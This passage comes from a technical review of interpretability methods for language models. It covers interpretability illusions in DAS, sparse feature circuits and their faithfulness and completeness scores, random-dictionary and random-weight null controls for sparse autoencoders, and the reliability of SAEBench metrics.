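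Tanyel and Ayvaz note in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) that Wu and others disputed this interpretation in 2024. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network. Rotating its hidden state can make the illusory direction carry the signal and turn the original signal direction into a mixture of dormant and disconnected parts. They argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to the GPT-2 result, because a similar rotation there would have to mix activations from different components of the model.

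Tanyel and Ayvaz approach the problem through the size of the effect. If the activation changes by $\Delta$ between two inputs and $w$ is the output's gradient, patching a direction $d$ of length 1 has an approximate effect of

$$e(d) = (d^\top w)(d^\top \Delta) .$$

Over any full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. For one pair of inputs, the largest possible effect is

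$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w^\top \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big) .$$

In the tiny network, this maximum is 2.08 times the effect of patching the whole hidden state. A method that searched only for the largest effect would choose that direction instead of the one that carries the signal.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in real models. In six small models judging film reviews, DAS trained with the usual cross-entropy loss found a direction in the final activation that moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the whole activation did. Across 14 models, changing only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input, removed most of the excess. A larger effect from a learned direction is therefore not stronger evidence that the model uses that direction. Researchers should also patch the whole activation at the same place and report both results.

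SAE training doesn't reward an effect on the output, so a typical latent is less exposed to this problem than a direction learned by DAS. But searching thousands of latents for the largest effect could reintroduce the problem. If later weights can't read part of the decoder direction, a useful check is to remove that part and repeat the swap.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues extend these tests from single latents to networks of latents, called sparse feature circuits. Each circuit is a graph whose links show how latents at different layers affect one another and the output. Their method compares pairs of inputs, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects, and measures a quantity $m$, such as the difference between the logits of two verb forms.

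Suppose an earlier latent has value $u$ on the original input and $u'$ on the paired one, and a later latent has value $v$. The method estimates the effect that passes through the link between them as

$$\text{link} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\,(u' - u) .$$

If $u$ falls from 2 to 0, the later latent $v$ changes by 0.5 per unit of $u$, and $m$ changes by 0.4 per unit of $v$, the link's value is 0.4 × 0.5 × (−2) = −0.4. The derivative between the two latents leaves out routes through other latents in the graph, which have their own links. Like any gradient estimate, the result can be wrong for large changes.

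Once the method has selected a circuit $C$ from the whole model $M$, researchers set everything outside it to its average value and measure $m(C)$. If $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when every part of the graph has its average value, faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's average result. To test completeness, researchers set only the circuit to its average values and calculate $F(M \setminus C)$ for the rest of the model, which should be near 0. For example, suppose $m$ is 4 for the whole model, 3.2 for the circuit, 1.2 for the rest of the model, and 0 when every part has its average value. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.8, but the rest of the model scores 0.3, so the circuit is missing something that can help with the task. If either of two latents is enough to produce the right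 answer, a circuit containing only one of them could have perfect faithfulness and still fail the completeness test.

The graph also includes the SAE error terms, which make the description of each activation exact but are hard to interpret and may account for much of the circuit's faithfulness. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.8 and its error terms alone score 0.5, the latents have added only 0.3. Researchers should therefore also score the circuit without its error terms, though removing them can damage the model in general. Marks, Rager and colleagues found that removing the error terms in the residual stream severely reduced performance, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Ablating a few of the circuit's parts eliminated the model's ability to do the task even with every error term left in place, so the error terms were not sufficient without those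 parts.

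## Checking that a random dictionary would fail the same tests

A high score on any of these tests is evidence of learned features only if a dictionary that could not have learned them would score lower. Researchers check this with a null control, in which they repeat the whole analysis on a version of the system that can't contain what they are looking for.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for testing many regions at once. Language models with random weights can produce similar false findings. Correcting for multiple tests removes the simplest ones, but some effects are well above chance and still no larger than in a random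 network. Detecting these requires comparing the trained network with a random one. Twenty randomized versions of the network are enough for a test at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ versions is $1/(B+1)$.

Researchers can randomise either the SAE's dictionary or the language model. They randomise the dictionary to test whether SAE training found anything, and the language model to test whether the structure the SAE found came from the language model's training.

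### Recovering known features

Synthetic data allows a more direct test because the researcher knows the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues created 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and added together about 20 of them for each input. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. All features were equally common in one version of the data, while in the other their frequencies had a long tail, from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. The table gives the share of features that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one latent.

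| SAE type | Equal frequencies | Long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three SAE types that did badly still explained about 67% of the variance when features were equally common and 71% when their frequencies were long-tailed. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 equally common features. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

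The long-tailed result looks worse when one counts distinct features than when one counts how often they occur. The SAEs found almost only the most common features. With these frequencies, the most common 8% account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. TopK may therefore have missed most of the features while still covering nearly all feature occurrences in the data.

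The task is also hard for any SAE with an ordinary encoder. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.1, so projecting an input onto one true direction picks up interference from the other active features, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The projection is about 1 for an active feature, but the largest projection among the 3,180 inactive features would be about 1.5. An encoder that only projected onto the true directions would often pick the wrong features, so a wrong dictionary could reconstruct the inputs just as well.

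TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the directions are recoverable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also call its advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because TopK SAEs with random parts scored about as well as trained ones on real activations. But they argue that these tests can't identify good dictionaries, so the similar scores are little evidence that TopK failed to recover real features.

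TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. With 100 active latents, the cosine similarity between each true feature and its best-matching latent averaged 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the other types.

### Freezing part of the SAE

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three controls:

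- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can learn a little. After each step, the training procedure pulls back any direction whose cosine with its starting point has fallen below 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions are random and never change, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

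They trained each version on 500 million tokens. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing. Causal editing is the *RAVEL* test of whether one fact about a city can be changed while preserving others.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
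|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

They also measured interpretability by having GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents and then use each description to predict which passages activated the latent. Half of the passages activated it, so guessing would again score 0.5.

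The controls scored about as well as trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, the probing and causal editing scores come from different controls, and no single control did this well on every test. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing and 0.66 on probing.

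A control is fair for a test only if it randomises the part of the SAE that the test measures. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its latents can learn to fire on real concepts, and its high probing score isn't surprising. When the encoder was frozen instead, the probing score fell to 0.64, and only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Causal editing also relies on the decoder directions, and freezing them lowered the editing score to 0.55. At this layer, trained SAEs clearly beat the most relevant control on each test.

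At the other two sites, the causal-editing test couldn't distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it changes none of the targeted facts and preserves all the others. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the controls scored 0.49 to 0.51. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

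Across all three sites, trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. With three seeds per version, a real difference can easily miss significance, so the other 19 comparisons aren't good evidence that the controls did equally well.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

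A cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Suppose a latent starts with the random direction $r$, and $f$ is a feature direction perpendicular to it. The latent can then learn the direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, that is about 29 standard deviations above the average for a random direction. Latents can do better together. If four of them learn the same feature in this way, and their random parts are perpendicular, the sum of their directions has a cosine of 0.83 with the feature.

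Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is less than $10^{-315}$. This rules out a latent that matches the feature's direction exactly, but a latent can carry a lot of information about a feature without an exact match.

With a stricter limit of 0.95, the score for causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the score for probing from 0.66 to 0.64. But that limit still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a chosen feature. When the same kind of random directions couldn't move at all, the causal editing score fell to 0.56. The soft-frozen decoder's success at causal editing therefore seems to depend on the little it can learn, which makes it a poor example of a random dictionary.

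Korznikov and colleagues chose the 0.8 limit because ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting directions early in training. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. This result makes shared starting weights a more plausible explanation for the close matches McCann found between briefly trained SAEs. The result is weaker evidence about fully trained SAEs, whose latents can keep changing long after reconstruction levels off.

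### SAEs on untrained language models

An SAE trained on a language model with random weights can find structure in the model's activations, but the model did not learn that structure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several randomised versions. One version used the weights each model had before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either kept or replaced the token embeddings. As a further control, they gave a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent representation.

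A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether each latent fired on highlighted tokens. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while scores for the noise control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is usually absent. If an embedding is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of properties, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

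$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

The directions have changed, but the same sparse properties remain for an SAE to find. In toy experiments, small random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

The main objection is that the scoring rewards trivial latents. A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* points out that latents that fire on a single token are the easiest to describe, and that random models have many of them. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a random one-layer model and found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature", but couldn't make sense of the others.

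Heap and colleagues' own data support this objection. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in randomised models most latents still fired mainly on one or a few tokens. They claim only that average interpretability scores can't show that SAEs find more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more there. A fairer comparison would match latents from the two kinds of model by how many different tokens they fire on.

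Random-weight models are a more useful control for some other tests. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a random GPT-2, and Lan and colleagues could match very few latents between a trained Pythia model and a random one. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that interpretability scores depend heavily on how researchers compute them. A score from one study is therefore a poor baseline for another.

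### What SAEBench measures

*SAEBench* combines eight tests and applies them to more than 200 SAEs. Six are loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption, *RAVEL* and unlearning. The other two delete latents and measure the effect on a classifier:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as gender and profession, and tests whether deleting a few latents fixes it.
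- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier.

A gain on one test often doesn't carry over to the others. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests at typical sparsity levels, despite their slightly worse reconstruction. An SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, which would explain nothing. The tests that need labels also cover only a small fraction of the concepts in a language model.

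Sparse probing, SCR and TPP use only the SAE and saved activations, so even a large gain on them can't show that the language model uses the latents. Sparse probing also has a low baseline, with probes on individual coordinates of the residual stream scoring 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen decoder and frozen encoder scored about the same.

A good test should also give a perfect dictionary the highest score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked this with 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data and a dictionary built from the true features. At its usual setting, SCR scored the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When SCR deleted 500 latents, its scores correlated at −0.64 with how closely the SAEs matched the true features. At the same setting on Gemma-2-2B, both SCR and TPP scores got worse as SAEs trained longer.

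Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, two of the five tests on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. Sparse probing tracked the true features much better, but it was too easy when the target was a single feature. Almost every SAE then scored above 0.99, even though the SAEs' average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Small gains are especially unreliable. Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka designs and could distinguish the differences between them from training noise on only 7 of 34 measures. On several others, including one-latent probing with the original datasets, a different design scored best for each of three training seeds.

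### Matching the control to the claim

Trained SAEs can clearly beat a random dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random encoder that has the same number of latents, with a similar number active on average. The score is 1 if the right match always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. On biomedical terms, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random encoder, which did worse than the raw activations. The random encoder was at some disadvantage because 11% of its latents never fired on the text used to set its sparsity.

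An SAE can beat a random control without beating a simpler method. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), steering with a random direction recovered 13.4% of the intended effect. All 15 SAEs did better, but only two beat the 64.3% recovered by steering with the difference between average activations. At larger doses the random direction recovered up to 48%, so the control has to use the same dose as the latent.

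Controls for reproducibility can randomise the directions or the pairing. *PhysSAE* (2026) compares the average cosine between matched latents from different seeds with the average for two random dictionaries of the same size. None of Li's shuffled pairs had similar enough effects to pass. This shows that the matching matters, but not whether training the decoder improved the matches.

| Claim about a latent | Control | Result that would count against the claim |
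|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | Latents from a frozen encoder and from a random-weight language model, matched by how many tokens they fire on | Descriptions predict the control latents' activity just as well |
| Reproducible | SAEs retrained from independent starting weights, with random dictionaries to set the chance level | The latent's best matches in the retrained SAEs are no closer than those in the random dictionaries |
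| Shared between models | A random-weight copy of the second model, and shuffled pairs | The latent matches the random copy, or its shuffled partners, just as well |
| Necessary | Removing latents that fire as often and as strongly, and subtracting random vectors of the same length | The control edits do as much damage to the same output |
| Able to control output | Random directions at the same dose, and the same edit with a frozen-decoder SAE | The control edits produce the intended change just as often, with no more side effects |
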